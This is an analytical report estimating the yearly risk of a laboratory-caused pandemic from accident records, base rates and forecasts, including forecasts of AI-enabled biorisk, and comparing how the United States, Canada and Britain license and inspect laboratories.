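The same review found 70 laboratory leaks between 1901 and 2024, with 702,267 deaths in total. The 1977 pandemic accounts for more than 99 per cent of those deaths, so the average deaths per leak depends almost entirely on that one event.

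### COVID-19

If COVID-19 began with a research accident, the number of laboratory-caused pandemics doubles and the death toll rises by many millions.

People who favour a natural origin for COVID-19 point to the Huanan market in Wuhan. Many of the first known patients had worked or shopped there, and traders sold live wild animals of species that can catch the virus. The SARS virus had also reached people through the animal trade, in 2002. People who favour a laboratory origin reply that Wuhan has a leading centre for research on bat coronaviruses, that the closest known relatives of the COVID-19 virus live far from the city, and that nobody has found an infected animal from the market. They also cite DEFUSE, a 2018 proposal for experiments on bat coronaviruses that would have involved the Wuhan Institute of Virology. An American agency rejected the proposal, and nobody has shown that the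 work went ahead.

The WHO's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens reported in June 2025 that the weight of the available evidence favoured a spillover from animals as the origin of Covid-19. The group did not rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not supplied information it had requested, including genetic sequences from early patients and details of safety conditions in Wuhan's laboratories.

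American intelligence agencies have disagreed about the origin of Covid-19. In 2023 four of them and the National Intelligence Council leaned towards a natural origin, with low confidence. The Department of Energy leaned towards a laboratory origin with low confidence, and the FBI with moderate confidence. The CIA was undecided until January 2025, when it favoured a laboratory origin with low confidence. The US government's public position is much firmer. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory escape as the true origin of the pandemic.

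In June 2026 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released declassified documents about the agencies' assessments of Covid's origin. Gabbard said they show that Anthony Fauci, formerly the government's leading infectious-disease official, influenced those assessments and later denied such contacts under oath (IANS, *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified documents alleging Fauci influenced Covid origin assessments*, 2026). If she is right, the agencies that favoured a natural origin deserve less trust on this question, but his influence would not be evidence about where the virus came from.

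Unlike the White House, scientists tend to favour a natural origin of COVID-19. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute surveyed 168 experts in 47 countries and published the results in 2024. They gave a natural origin an average probability of 77 per cent, with a median of 90 per cent. Williams and colleagues note that about one in five thought some other origin more likely than not. However, only 15 per cent of the 1,138 people invited gave usable answers, and critics objected that few of them specialised in biosafety. Only 22 per cent had heard of the DEFUSE proposal, while 33 per cent claimed to know a study that the surveyors had made up. The survey is decent evidence of what experts in related fields believe, but many of them had not looked closely at the dispute.

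Another approach is to compare COVID-19 with known laboratory accidents. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* lists 33 warning signs drawn from seven well-studied cases, each of which shows between 13 and 19 of them. COVID-19 shows 19. The strength of this evidence for a laboratory origin depends on how many signs natural outbreaks usually show, and some signs, such as slow government action and misinformation, are common in natural outbreaks too.

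### A simple base rate

The years from 1950 to 2026 make 77 in all. If 1977 is the only laboratory-caused pandemic in that time, the rate is one in 77 years, or 1.3 per cent a year, and the chance of at least one in a decade is

**1 − (1 − 1/77)^10 ≈ 12 per cent.**

If COVID-19 is also counted as laboratory-caused, the rate is 2.6 per cent a year and 23 per cent a decade. Someone unsure of its origin can average the estimates with and without it, weighted by how likely each origin is. The surveyed experts gave a 23 per cent chance that its origin was not natural. If all of that is assigned to a laboratory accident, the chance per decade is about 15 per cent (0.77 × 12 + 0.23 × 23).

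One event in 77 years is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.03 to 7 per cent a year. The estimate also depends on the choice of starting year. Counting from 1977 itself would give 2 per cent a year, and counting from 1933, when researchers first isolated a human influenza virus, would give 1.1 per cent. These differences are small compared with the statistical uncertainty.

A more serious problem is that the calculation treats a laboratory of the 1950s and one of today as equally risky. Far more research is done now, which should raise the risk, but laboratories also take more care, which should lower it. One published model is meant to correct for the growth in research. It assumes that the number of laboratory-caused pandemics is proportional to the amount of risky research, and estimates that amount from recorded accidents, the number of BSL-4 laboratories and the number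 of virology papers, all of which fit a growth rate of 2.5 per cent a year. The model gives a 56 per cent chance of at least one laboratory-caused pandemic in the ten years from 2024 if only the 1977 pandemic is counted as laboratory-caused, and 76 per cent if COVID-19 is counted as well.

Growth raises the estimate because most research is recent. The one past pandemic therefore came out of less research than 77 years at today's level would have produced, and the next decade will add a lot more. But growth of 2.5 per cent a year is not enough to explain the model's results. At that rate, the next ten years would bring about 28 per cent as much research as all the years before them. One past pandemic would then imply an expected 0.28 pandemics in the next decade, or a 25 per cent chance of at least one. The model also allows for uncertainty about the rate, usually done by adding about half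 an event to the count. That would raise the chance to 31 per cent, or 46 per cent with two past pandemics.

The published figures of 56 and 76 per cent fit a growth rate of nearly 6 per cent a year, which is higher than the stated rate. Either the stated rate is wrong or something else in the model raises the results. Until someone explains the difference, the lower figures are more credible.

The model's author thinks the results are too high for other reasons. Safety has improved since the 1970s, the number of virology papers may have levelled off, and governments would surely tighten the rules after a confirmed laboratory-caused pandemic. When the author ran the model using only events up to 1977, it gave a more than 90 per cent chance of two or more such pandemics by now, which looks like an overestimate. Even taken at face value, the model predicts 1.2 or 2.1 laboratory-caused pandemics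 per decade, fewer than the long-run average of 2.5 per decade for all pandemics, including small ones.

### Does the answer about COVID-19 matter for policy?

According to a popular argument, one event should not change anyone's estimate of the risk much. In its invented example, someone thinks it equally likely that laboratory-caused pandemics are common, with a 33 per cent chance per decade, or rare, with a 10 per cent chance. Their overall estimate is the average, about 21 per cent.

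If they learn that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, the weight on the "common" theory rises from 50 to about 76 per cent, because such an event was 3.3 times as likely under that theory as under the other. The overall estimate rises to 27.5 per cent. If they learn that COVID-19 had a natural origin, the estimate falls only to about 20 per cent. Anyone who would restrict dangerous research at 27.5 per cent would probably do so at 20 per cent too, so on these numbers the policy should be the same in both cases.

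The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on the starting estimate. Under both theories in the example, laboratory-caused pandemics are already fairly common, whereas estimates from accident records are much lower. Someone who gives a 95 per cent chance to a risk of 0.2 per cent per decade and a 5 per cent chance to a risk of 20 per cent per decade has an overall estimate of 1.2 per cent. Proof of a laboratory origin would raise that to about 17 per cent, a fourteenfold increase, while proof of a natural origin would lower it only to 1.0 per cent. Settling the origin therefore matters much more to people who are not yet worried than to people who already are, and policy has to persuade the first group.

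People who start with a low estimate of the risk also need stronger evidence to accept that COVID-19 came from a laboratory accident, so the disputed evidence available now should raise their estimate by much less than fourteenfold.

The answer also matters because a second event doubles the yearly risk in the simple base rate, which would change the verdict on any policy whose costs and benefits are close. If COVID-19 came from research, the details would show which measure had failed. An infection caught while collecting samples from bats would call for different rules from one caught in a BSL-2 laboratory. A confirmed case would also make such rules much easier to pass, whatever its effect on the estimates, since legislators tend to act after disasters.

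### What forecasters expect

Forecasters can weigh the past record against changes in research and safety, but their forecasts are hard to check. The largest forecasting effort to cover this subject is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, ran from June to October 2022. The institute asked 89 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests) and 80 experts to debate and revise their forecasts.

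Williams explains in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that only 14 of the experts specialised in biological risk, and eight of those were graduate students. These specialists gave a median forecast of 0.5 laboratory escapes killing more than 1,000 people by 2050, and the superforecasters gave 0.68. Spread evenly over 28 years, those forecasts are 1.8 and 2.4 per cent a year, close to the base rates for one and two past pandemics respectively.

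The similarity is partly a coincidence of how the events are defined. An outbreak with 1,000 deaths can be much smaller than a pandemic, so these figures should be higher than an estimate for pandemics alone. For every outbreak that kills at least 1,000 people, a panel will judge the probability that it came from a laboratory, and the tournament will add that probability to its total. A probability of 30 per cent adds 0.3, so two large natural outbreaks of doubtful origin could add as much as one outbreak that probably came from a laboratory. The forecasts therefore depend partly on how much people will dispute the origins of future outbreaks.

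Like others who have estimated this risk, the forecasters disagreed about how far back to look and whether to count suspected escapes and near misses. They expected attacks to outnumber laboratory escapes at this scale. The specialists forecast 3.4 biological weapons attacks with more than 1,000 deaths by 2050, and the superforecasters forecast two. But the specialists' median forecast for attacks with more than 100,000 deaths was zero, which makes it hard to say what share of the risk of a large epidemic comes from accidents.

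The tournament also asked about a genetically engineered pathogen that kills more than 1 per cent of the world's population, about 80 million people, within five years. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts the answers into yearly rates, which for 2030 to 2050 are 0.06 per cent for the superforecasters and 0.35 per cent for the specialists. These rates include deliberate release but leave out accidents with natural pathogens. Neither the 1977 flu pandemic nor COVID-19 came near 80 million deaths.

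### Human-caused epidemics and AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's later study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, is more useful for comparison because it set a lower threshold. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert's estimate was 0.3 per cent. The study was mainly about biological weapons, but the institute's 2026 follow-up survey specifies that "human-caused" covers accidental as well as deliberate releases. If the 2025 participants read the term the same way, the median expert could assign at most 0.3 per cent to accidents alone.

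The forecasters' estimate is less than a quarter of the 1.3 per cent a year implied by the 1977 pandemic alone. Their threshold of 100,000 deaths cannot explain the difference, because the 1977 pandemic killed several times that many people. The forecasters must think either that research is much safer now or that 1977 was a fluke. Both views are reasonable, but neither is based on a measurement of how much safer laboratories have become.

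Participants also forecast how language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, would change the risk. The median expert expected the yearly risk to rise fivefold, to 1.5 per cent, if a model matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving problems in virology experiments. Most participants thought no model would do so until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had reached that level by April 2025.

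In another scenario, AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus, and the experts put the risk at 1.25 per cent. Their estimate fell back to 0.4 per cent if AI companies kept their models' weights private and made the models' safety rules harder to get around, and if governments required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Most of the added risk presumably comes from deliberate attacks, though amateurs could cause accidents too, and the safeguards are aimed at people outside established laboratories. The large reduction is therefore no evidence that licensing or inspecting laboratories would work equally well.

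*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 77 forecasters taken after o3 had passed the virology test. Their median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3 per cent, not 1.5, even though the survey used a slightly wider definition that also counted epidemics causing $1 trillion in damage. The participants differed from those in the 2025 study, but the result suggests that few people who learn that an AI has passed the test raise their estimate as much as the earlier experts said they would.

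The forecasters also predicted the outcome of a trial in which 153 novices tried basic laboratory tasks for eight weeks, some with AI models and some with only the internet. The median forecaster expected 27 per cent of the novices with AI to complete all three core tasks. In the trial, 5.2 per cent did, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After seeing the results, 26 forecasters lowered their estimate of the yearly risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median estimate fell to 0.2 per cent.

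The trial used AI models from mid-2025, and later models are more capable. If a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median forecaster would put the risk at 0.7 per cent.

The range of the forecasts is more informative than the median. Before the trial results, a quarter of the forecasters put the yearly risk at 0.005 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or more, a 200-fold spread. Knowledge of virology did not obviously help. Virologists predicted the trial least accurately, with a median forecast of 40 per cent for novices with AI, and superforecasters predicted it most accurately, with a median of 16 per cent.

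Good short-term forecasting may not carry over to events this rare. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 questions from its 2022 tournament that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public, though both underestimated progress in AI. But it would take centuries to find out whether a forecast of 0.3 per cent a year is better than one of 1 per cent.

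### The estimates side by side

The table puts all these estimates, and the worldwide ones from accident records, into the same units. Each yearly rate is assumed to stay the same for ten years. Where a source gives only a figure for a longer period, the yearly rate is an average. The estimates cover different events, so a lower number doesn't always mean a more optimistic view.

Estimates of the yearly risk of a laboratory-caused pandemic, excluding deliberate release, run from 0.008 to 13 per cent. Without the growth model, whose results do not match its stated inputs, the highest estimate is 3.2 per cent. Estimates based on accident records are below 1 per cent, and those based on the number of past pandemics are higher. Part of the gap arises because the accident-based estimates leave out vaccine trials and most of them cover only influenza and coronavirus research. The rest comes from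 weak evidence for both methods.

| Estimate | Kind of number | Per year | Per ten years | Includes deliberate release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klotz, pandemic from 14 influenza institutions | Accident records and a guess about spread | 0.5% | 5% | No |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie's scaling of Gryphon's figures, accidents only | Model, scaled up by a guess | 0.008–0.4% | 0.08–4% | No |
| Same scaling, with the infection rates Undark reports | Model, scaled up by a guess | 0.2–0.5% | 2–5% | No |
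| Base rate, 1977 only | Count of one event | 1.3% | 12% | No |
| Base rate, 1977 and COVID-19 | Count of two events, one disputed | 2.6% | 23% | No |
| Growth model, 1977 only | Model | 8% | 56% | No |
| Growth model, 1977 and COVID-19 | Model | 13% | 76% | No |
| Illustrative update, COVID-19 natural | Invented example | 2.2% | 20% | No |
| Illustrative update, COVID-19 from a laboratory | Invented example | 3.2% | 27.5% | No |
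| Williams, escapes with over 1,000 deaths, specialists | Forecast | 1.8% | 16% | No |
| Williams, escapes with over 1,000 deaths, superforecasters | Forecast | 2.4% | 22% | No |
| Engineered pathogen killing over 1% of people, 2030–2050, superforecasters | Forecast | 0.06% | 0.6% | Yes |
| Engineered pathogen killing over 1% of people, 2030–2050, specialists | Forecast | 0.35% | 3% | Yes |
| Forecasting Research Institute, epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | Forecast | 0.3% | 3% | Yes |
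| Same, if AI matches top virologists on the test | Forecast | 1.5% | 14% | Yes |
| Same, if AI lets half of non-experts make influenza, without safeguards | Forecast | 1.25% | 12% | Yes |
| Same, if AI lets half of non-experts make influenza, with safeguards | Forecast | 0.4% | 4% | Yes |
| Parry and colleagues, after the trial results | Forecast | 0.2% | 2% | Yes |

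## How are laboratories licensed and inspected?

Many of these estimates rely on accident records from laboratories that already work under government rules, and those records exist largely because the rules require reports. The United States registers facilities that hold pathogens on a fixed list and leaves oversight of most other research to committees inside universities and institutes. Canada requires a licence for almost all work with human pathogens. Britain regulates laboratories mainly as dangerous workplaces, under the same inspectorate that covers factories and building sites.

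| | US select agent rules | US biosafety committees | Canada | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a duty | Holding a listed pathogen or toxin | Genetic modification research at an institution with NIH money | Work with pathogens in risk groups 2 to 4 and certain toxins | First use of a pathogen in groups 2 to 4, riskier genetic modification, or holding a listed animal pathogen |
| Who checks | CDC and the Department of Agriculture | The institution's own committee | Public Health Agency of Canada | Health and Safety Executive |
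| How long permission lasts | Usually three years | Set project by project | Up to five years, less for the most dangerous pathogens | Often no permission needed, only notice |
| What laboratories must report | Thefts, losses and releases, immediately | Serious accidents within 30 days, some immediately | Exposures, infections, releases and missing material | Accidents that released or could have released a dangerous pathogen |
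| Penalties | Suspension, fines, prison | Loss of NIH funding | Loss of licence, fines, prison | Orders to stop work, unlimited fines, prison |

### Registration of select agents

The CDC and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which has existed in its present form since 2003. Congress ordered it after letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, so the program aims to keep pathogens from terrorists as well as prevent accidents. An institution must register before it holds, uses or transfers anything on the program's list, which includes the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, the Ebola and SARS viruses, avian influenza, several diseases of livestock and crops, and toxins such as ricin.

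An application names the pathogens, the rooms, the planned work and every person who will have access. The FBI checks each of those people against criminal and other records. In 2024 the checks barred 18 people, seven of them because they were in the country illegally, and none of the grounds concerned laboratory skill. Inspectors then visit the site, and the institution gets its certificate only after meeting every requirement. It must renew the registration at least every three years, which usually involves a full inspection. Inspectors can also come unannounced, or to check a new room or a past failing. Changes of plan need approval too, and the program approved 960 of them in 2024, more than half to the description of the work.

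The Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered institutions and 8,902 people with access to select agents and toxins in 2024, according to its latest full annual report. Inspectors made 196 visits that year. Of the institutions, 181 were approved to work at BSL-3 and eight at BSL-4, and many were approved for more than one level.

Lipsitch and Inglesby's infection rate included laboratories at every biosafety level. If the BSL-3 share in 2004 to 2010 was the same as in 2024, about 79 per cent, correcting for this raises the rate from 0.2 to 0.25 per cent. That is a small change for an estimate based on four infections.

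A laboratory has to register only if it holds an agent on the list, and the list omits some that could cause a pandemic. The list in force in 2024 left out the MERS virus, and it covered the COVID-19 virus only in hybrids with the SARS virus. Of the human influenza strains that no longer circulate, it included only the reconstructed 1918 virus, so a laboratory could have held the H2N2 strain of 1957, or the kind of H1N1 strain that returned in 1977, without registering. Weakened strains of listed agents can also be exempted. In 2009 a researcher in Chicago died of an infection with an exempt, weakened strain of the plague bacterium. He had an undiagnosed excess of iron in his body, which probably made the strain dangerous to him.

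#### Releases and penalties

A "release" in the program's records can be as minor as a needle prick, a torn glove or a spill outside a safety cabinet. Laboratories reported 273 releases in 2024. The program judged that 231 of them had exposed a worker, but nobody fell ill. Registered institutions reported 83 of the releases. The other 190 reports came from unregistered laboratories, which must also report releases and often encounter a select agent only when it turns up in a patient's sample.

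The difference is larger in the number of people affected. Laboratories offered 945 people monitoring or treatment after releases, and 876 of them, more than nine in ten, worked at unregistered sites, which the program does not routinely inspect. These exposures matter less for pandemics because the select agents that laboratories most often find in human samples are botulinum toxin and the bacteria that cause botulism, brucellosis and tularaemia, which rarely or never spread from person to person.

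A year without illness does not show that registered laboratories have become safer. At an infection rate of 0.25 per cent per institution per year, 230 institutions would have about 0.6 infections a year on average, and a 56 per cent chance of having none.

The law allows fines of up to $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an institution, before adjustment for inflation, and prison for anyone who knowingly holds select agents without registration. The program can also suspend or revoke a registration. An institution with serious failings must correct them within 30 days or agree to a supervised plan. In 2024 the program did not suspend or revoke any registrations. It placed one institution on a new plan and referred another with poor inventory records to investigators who can seek a fine. It also received nine reports of lost material. One institution found its material, and the program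 attributed the other eight reports to record-keeping errors.

The program takes the small number of violations as evidence that most institutions comply. That may be right, but lenient inspectors would also report few violations. Comparing findings from announced and unannounced visits would be a better test, but the annual report does not list them separately.

Inspection also depends on the federal budget. In autumn 2025 Congress let funding lapse for 43 days, and the Federal Select Agent Program ran at reduced capacity. It still issued 164 final inspection reports that year, 88 per cent of them within its target of 30 working days (Federal Select Agent Program, 2026). The lapse caused 19 of the 20 late reports. Inspectors raised only two matters that year that called for immediate action.

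The two agencies that run the program also run some of the laboratories it regulates. Federal laboratories make up 13 per cent of registered institutions. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the program was not fully independent of the laboratories it oversees. Britain had a similar arrangement before 2007, with consequences described below.

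### Biosafety committees and the NIH draft

Most American research on pathogens involves no select agents. The main safeguard for this research is the institutional biosafety committee, which each institution appoints to review planned experiments and choose a containment level. The NIH introduced these committees in the 1970s, soon after scientists learned to combine DNA from different organisms. Each committee needs at least five members, two of them from outside the institution. Institutions that receive NIH money for research with altered or synthetic genetic material must follow the agency's guidelines.

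Under the guidelines, a project that uses a natural pathogen without altering its genes does not need the committee's approval, however dangerous the pathogen is, though many institutions ask for it anyway. The only penalty for breaking the guidelines is the loss of grants. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* finds no overarching federal law on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties, apart from the select agent rules, and reports that federal policy generally does not cover privately funded research. Neither system generally covers a company that uses its own money to work with a natural influenza strain that is not on the select agent list.

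On 19 August 2026 the NIH published a draft policy that would close the first gap and leave the second mostly open. The policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would cover biomedical laboratory research that may endanger human health and involves natural agents of human disease, genetically modified cells or organisms, or toxins. An institution that receives any NIH money would have to apply the policy to all such research, including projects with other funders. The policy would not apply to a company with no NIH money.

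NIH (2026) sets out the main changes beside the current rules:

| Subject | Current guidelines | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| Research covered | Altered or synthetic genetic material | All biohazards, but no longer modified plants |
| Institution's duty to the NIH | Register its committee and update the details every year | Obtain approval of a written assurance, valid for four years |
| Incidents at BSL-3 and BSL-4 | Report overt or potential exposures immediately | Report any incident |
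| Incidents at BSL-2 | Report overt exposures immediately | Report those needing treatment specific to the pathogen, and any that might infect a worker or endanger the community |
| Publication of incidents | On request, under freedom of information law | On the institution's public website |
| Lower containment than usual | NIH must approve | NIH approves the first request for groups 3 and 4, and the committee decides for group 2 |
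| Review of routine work | Committee | One or more members may approve it for the committee |

An assurance is an institution's written promise to comply, with information about its policies and procedures. NIH staff would read it, but that would not involve inspecting the laboratories. The draft would therefore have its effect mainly through the committees and publicity.

The draft would tighten oversight in some places and loosen it in others. Institutions would no longer report a BSL-2 exposure to the NIH if it required only first aid, but they would have to record it and publish the report. One committee member could approve work with natural risk group 2 pathogens, including ordinary seasonal influenza, which on Gryphon's figures could account for much of the risk. The NIH defends these changes by arguing that committees spend too much time on low-risk work.

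The current guidelines require a committee's approval for trials that give people altered genetic material. The draft would extend this requirement to trials of any product that can multiply in the body or pass to others, and of natural pathogens of risk group 2 or higher. A vaccine trial is one proposed explanation for the 1977 pandemic. Under the draft, a trial of a traditional weakened influenza vaccine would need approval, at least at an institution with NIH money. The draft would not require approval for fieldwork, because it covers research "in laboratory settings".

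#### What an incident report would contain

The draft includes a compulsory incident form on which institutions must report the containment level, the pathogen and strain, how the accident happened, what protective equipment people wore, what training they had and when, and any departures from written procedures. Institutions must also give the root cause and explain how they will address it, with dates for any steps not yet taken. NIH (2026) asks for plain language so that the public can follow. Reports would name no one involved except the lead scientist, and institutions could black out trade secrets and details that threaten security.

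Published reports of this kind would give researchers far better information on the causes of accidents, but not accident rates, because the form does not record how many people do similar work or for how many hours. Without those numbers, nobody could tell whether a laboratory with five reports is more dangerous than one with a single report or just busier. Adding both numbers to the four-yearly assurance would fix this at little cost.

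Since June 2025, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, the committees have had to post their meeting minutes online.

#### Where the draft stands

Comments on the draft closed on 19 October 2026. NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026), a presentation from February, had scheduled the final policy for the autumn. A Harvard Medical School list of rule changes, updated after 26 October, still has the draft on its watchlist of future changes. The policy would take effect six months after final publication, so a final text in December 2026 would not bind anyone before June 2027. The older guidelines apply until the new policy takes effect.

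### Canada's licences

Canada licenses universities, hospitals and private companies according to the pathogens they handle, regardless of who funds them. The Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, which came fully into force in December 2015, requires a licence from the Public Health Agency of Canada to produce, store, use, import or otherwise handle pathogens in risk groups 2, 3 and 4. A licence lasts up to five years for group 2 and less for the higher groups. The requirement covers salmonella as well as Ebola, so the H2N2 strain that an American company could hold without registering would need a licence in Canada.

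The licence holder must appoint a biological safety officer, follow the national containment standard and, if it does research, give the agency a plan for overseeing that work. People who handle the most sensitive pathogens need a security clearance. Government inspectors concentrate on high-containment laboratories and visit only some of the group 2 sites, which are much more numerous. Penalties rise with the danger and include suspension of the licence, fines that can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars and, for people who recklessly or deliberately endanger the public, prison.

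Unlike the United States, Canada also has a national count of exposures that can be compared with the number of licences. Licence holders must report any incident that infected someone or may have done so. The agency publishes yearly totals by type of institution, without naming individual institutions. In 2016, the first full year, laboratories reported about 45 incidents that exposed about 100 people. The number of incidents rose to close to 90 in 2018 and later fell. With 800 to 1,000 active licences, this is roughly four to nine exposure incidents a year per 100 licences.

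Only a few of these exposures each year lead to a suspected or confirmed laboratory-acquired infection, a yearly rate of a few tenths of a per cent per licence. That is close to the 0.2 to 0.34 per cent from American select agent records, but the two figures measure different things. Most Canadian incidents involve group 2 pathogens, often in hospitals and teaching laboratories. One licence can cover many laboratories at a university, so the infection rate per laboratory must be lower than the rate per licence.

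Trends in reported accidents are also hard to interpret. The number of reported incidents in Canada roughly doubled between 2016 and 2018, when the reporting system was new. Staff learning to use the system and chance are likelier explanations than laboratories becoming twice as dangerous in two years. Chance matters because such small yearly numbers vary a lot and a single incident can expose dozens of people.

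### Britain and the Pirbright leak

In Britain the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator, oversees laboratories. An employer must notify the HSE at least 20 working days before it first works with pathogens in groups 2, 3 or 4 at a site. For most pathogens the employer doesn't need permission, though the HSE can object. More dangerous kinds of genetic modification need the HSE's consent in advance. Pathogens that threaten livestock need a government licence under a separate order. Laboratories must report any accident that released or could have released a dangerous pathogen. Inspectors visit the highest-containment sites most often and can order a laboratory to stop work at once. Courts can impose unlimited fines and up to two years in prison.

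Before 2007, the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) both licensed and inspected work with animal pathogens. On 3 August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease appeared on a farm in Surrey, a few miles from a laboratory site at Pirbright. The strain came from a 1967 outbreak in Britain and no longer circulated in animals. The Institute for Animal Health, a publicly funded research centre, and Merial, a vaccine manufacturer, were both working with it at Pirbright.

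Teams led by the HSE and by the microbiologist Brian Spratt investigated. Merial grew thousands of litres of virus, while the institute used tiny amounts. Merial treated its waste water with acid, which did not kill all the virus. The water then ran through underground pipes to a second plant, where the institute treated it with caustic soda, so the pipes could contain live virus even when everything worked as planned. The pipes were old, leaking and damaged by tree roots. Heavy rain in July probably washed virus into the soil, and lorries from a building project on the site then carried the mud along the road towards the farm. The investigators thought this was the most likely route but could not prove it.

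The outbreak reached eight farms. Iain Anderson, who reviewed the government's response, put the cost at £47 million for the government and £100 million for the livestock industry. The local authority did not prosecute because it saw no realistic prospect of a conviction.

Pirbright had licences, regular inspections and high containment inside its buildings, but the leak came from pipes shared by two organisations. Both had known for several years that the pipes were in poor condition, but they had not agreed who should pay to replace them. An inspector with the power and the will to stop production could have fixed that problem, which was beyond the reach of checks on staff, cabinets and paperwork.

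Bill Callaghan, a former head of Britain's health and safety commission, reviewed the regulation of animal pathogens later that year. He found that Defra had conflicting roles because it both regulated the site and paid for much of the research there. He recommended a single regulator for human and animal pathogens. The HSE took over inspecting animal pathogen laboratories in 2008, while the government's agriculture authorities continued to issue the licences. Britain still has separate rules for human pathogens, animal pathogens and genetic modification, but the HSE now enforces all of them.

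The Pirbright case is evidence against having regulators pay for the work they inspect. It is weaker evidence about whether inspection in general prevents accidents, since nobody knows how many leaks inspectors had prevented there and elsewhere.

### Proposals for stronger oversight

#### One national agency

The Government Accountability Office has argued since 2009 that one federal body should oversee high-containment laboratories in the United States, partly because no agency knew how many there were. In 2022 Ritterson, Casagrande and other members of the Gryphon team, whose risk assessment had lacked accident data, called for a national agency for biorisk management. The agency could write rules for both publicly and privately funded laboratories, inspect them, and fund research on which precautions work.

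In a meeting summarised by NIH (2026), representatives of the campaign group Biosafety Now wanted the NIH's new policy to apply universally and become law, with transparency as a central principle. Only Congress could make the policy a universal law, because the NIH has no power over laboratories it does not fund.

Many researchers and safety staff would rather strengthen existing oversight. At a meeting with members of the American Society for Microbiology, some participants preferred to give local biosafety officers more authority rather than require scientists to seek federal approval for certain experiments (NIH, 2026). Public health laboratories pointed out that they already answer to several federal regulators with overlapping rules (NIH, 2026). ABSA International (2026), the association of biosafety professionals, also asked the NIH to avoid duplicating or contradicting existing requirements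 and to separate federal and local responsibilities clearly. *One Risk Architecture, Not One Giant Rulebook* (Lingenfelter, 2026) proposes a compromise in which existing regulators use the same method to judge risk, so that similar dangers get similar oversight wherever the work happens.

The disagreement is partly about knowledge and partly about independence. A local officer knows the rooms, people and experiments far better than an inspector who comes every three years, but the officer's employer pays for any repairs the officer recommends. Pirbright's pipes show the weakness of relying on people on site. A single agency would not automatically be independent, especially if it also funded research or ran laboratories. The strongest argument for one is that the law does not require privately funded laboratories to have a committee at all, so better local committees would still leave a gap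 in coverage.

#### An independent accident investigator

Some advocates want laboratory accidents investigated by a body like the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates airliner crashes in the United States. They argue that an institution should not investigate its own accidents. The board has no power to punish anyone, and courts may not use its conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so witnesses have less reason to hide mistakes. It publishes the cause of each crash and recommends changes to the whole industry. Under the NIH's draft, each institution would work out the root cause of its own incidents, and a university that fears losing grants has an obvious reason to blame a careless student instead of a poor ventilation system.

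Laboratories have had investigations of this kind only after serious cases, as with the inquiries at Pirbright and the international team that went to Singapore in 2003. A permanent body could also study near misses, which are far more common. Most of the 273 American releases in 2024 were minor, so investigators would have to choose the few with wider lessons, such as any infection with a virus that spreads between people, or any failure to kill a pathogen before someone took it out of containment. Institutions might also object to outsiders publishing weaknesses that a thief could exploit. The draft's allowance for blacking out sensitive details is one answer, though institutions could also use it to hide embarrassing ones.

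#### Reporting without blame

Aviation also has a confidential system through which pilots and air traffic controllers report their own mistakes. NASA runs it rather than the regulator, and people who report promptly gain some protection from penalties. In 2014 a panel of federal experts on select agents recommended a voluntary, anonymous and non-punitive reporting system for American research laboratories. Tim Trevan, a former United Nations weapons inspector, argued in *Nature* the following year that biologists should learn from how airlines and nuclear plants study their errors.

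University safety managers made the same case to the NIH at a 2026 meeting of their association. Some participants argued that anonymity would encourage people to report, and others that the duty to report should depend on the risk (NIH, 2026). Participants also expected smaller institutions to struggle with a wider policy because they have fewer resources.

Mandatory public reporting of accidents makes it harder to maintain a system without blame. The NIH's draft would put the lead scientist's name on a public website beside an account of what went wrong. This would increase openness, which Biosafety Now wants, and let a laboratory's neighbours learn about its accidents. It may also discourage a junior researcher from reporting a torn glove that nobody else saw, and a researcher whose exposure goes unreported won't be quarantined.

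Canada reduces the conflict by making reporting compulsory but naming no institution in the published figures. The drawback is that outsiders cannot see which laboratories have the most accidents. Separate systems could also serve the two purposes, as in aviation, with compulsory public reports for infections and escapes, which are hard to hide for long, and confidential reports for near misses. Nobody has measured how much either arrangement would increase reporting by laboratory staff.

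#### Outside auditors and ISO 35001

Private auditors could check laboratories that government inspectors rarely or never visit. They could already use ISO 35001, a standard for managing the risks of biological materials that the International Organization for Standardization published in 2019. An organisation that follows it identifies hazards, assigns responsibility, trains staff, investigates incidents, reviews the results and corrects what went wrong. It applies to laboratories of any size in any country. Adoption is voluntary, and a laboratory that wants a certificate hires an outside body to audit it.

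Filippa Lentzos and Gregory Koblentz, who lead Global BioLabs, a project that maps the world's high-containment laboratories, recommend that these laboratories adopt the standard. Funders or insurers could require certification without the need for a new agency. This requirement would reach laboratories in countries without a licensing law, and private companies in countries where the law covers only public grants.

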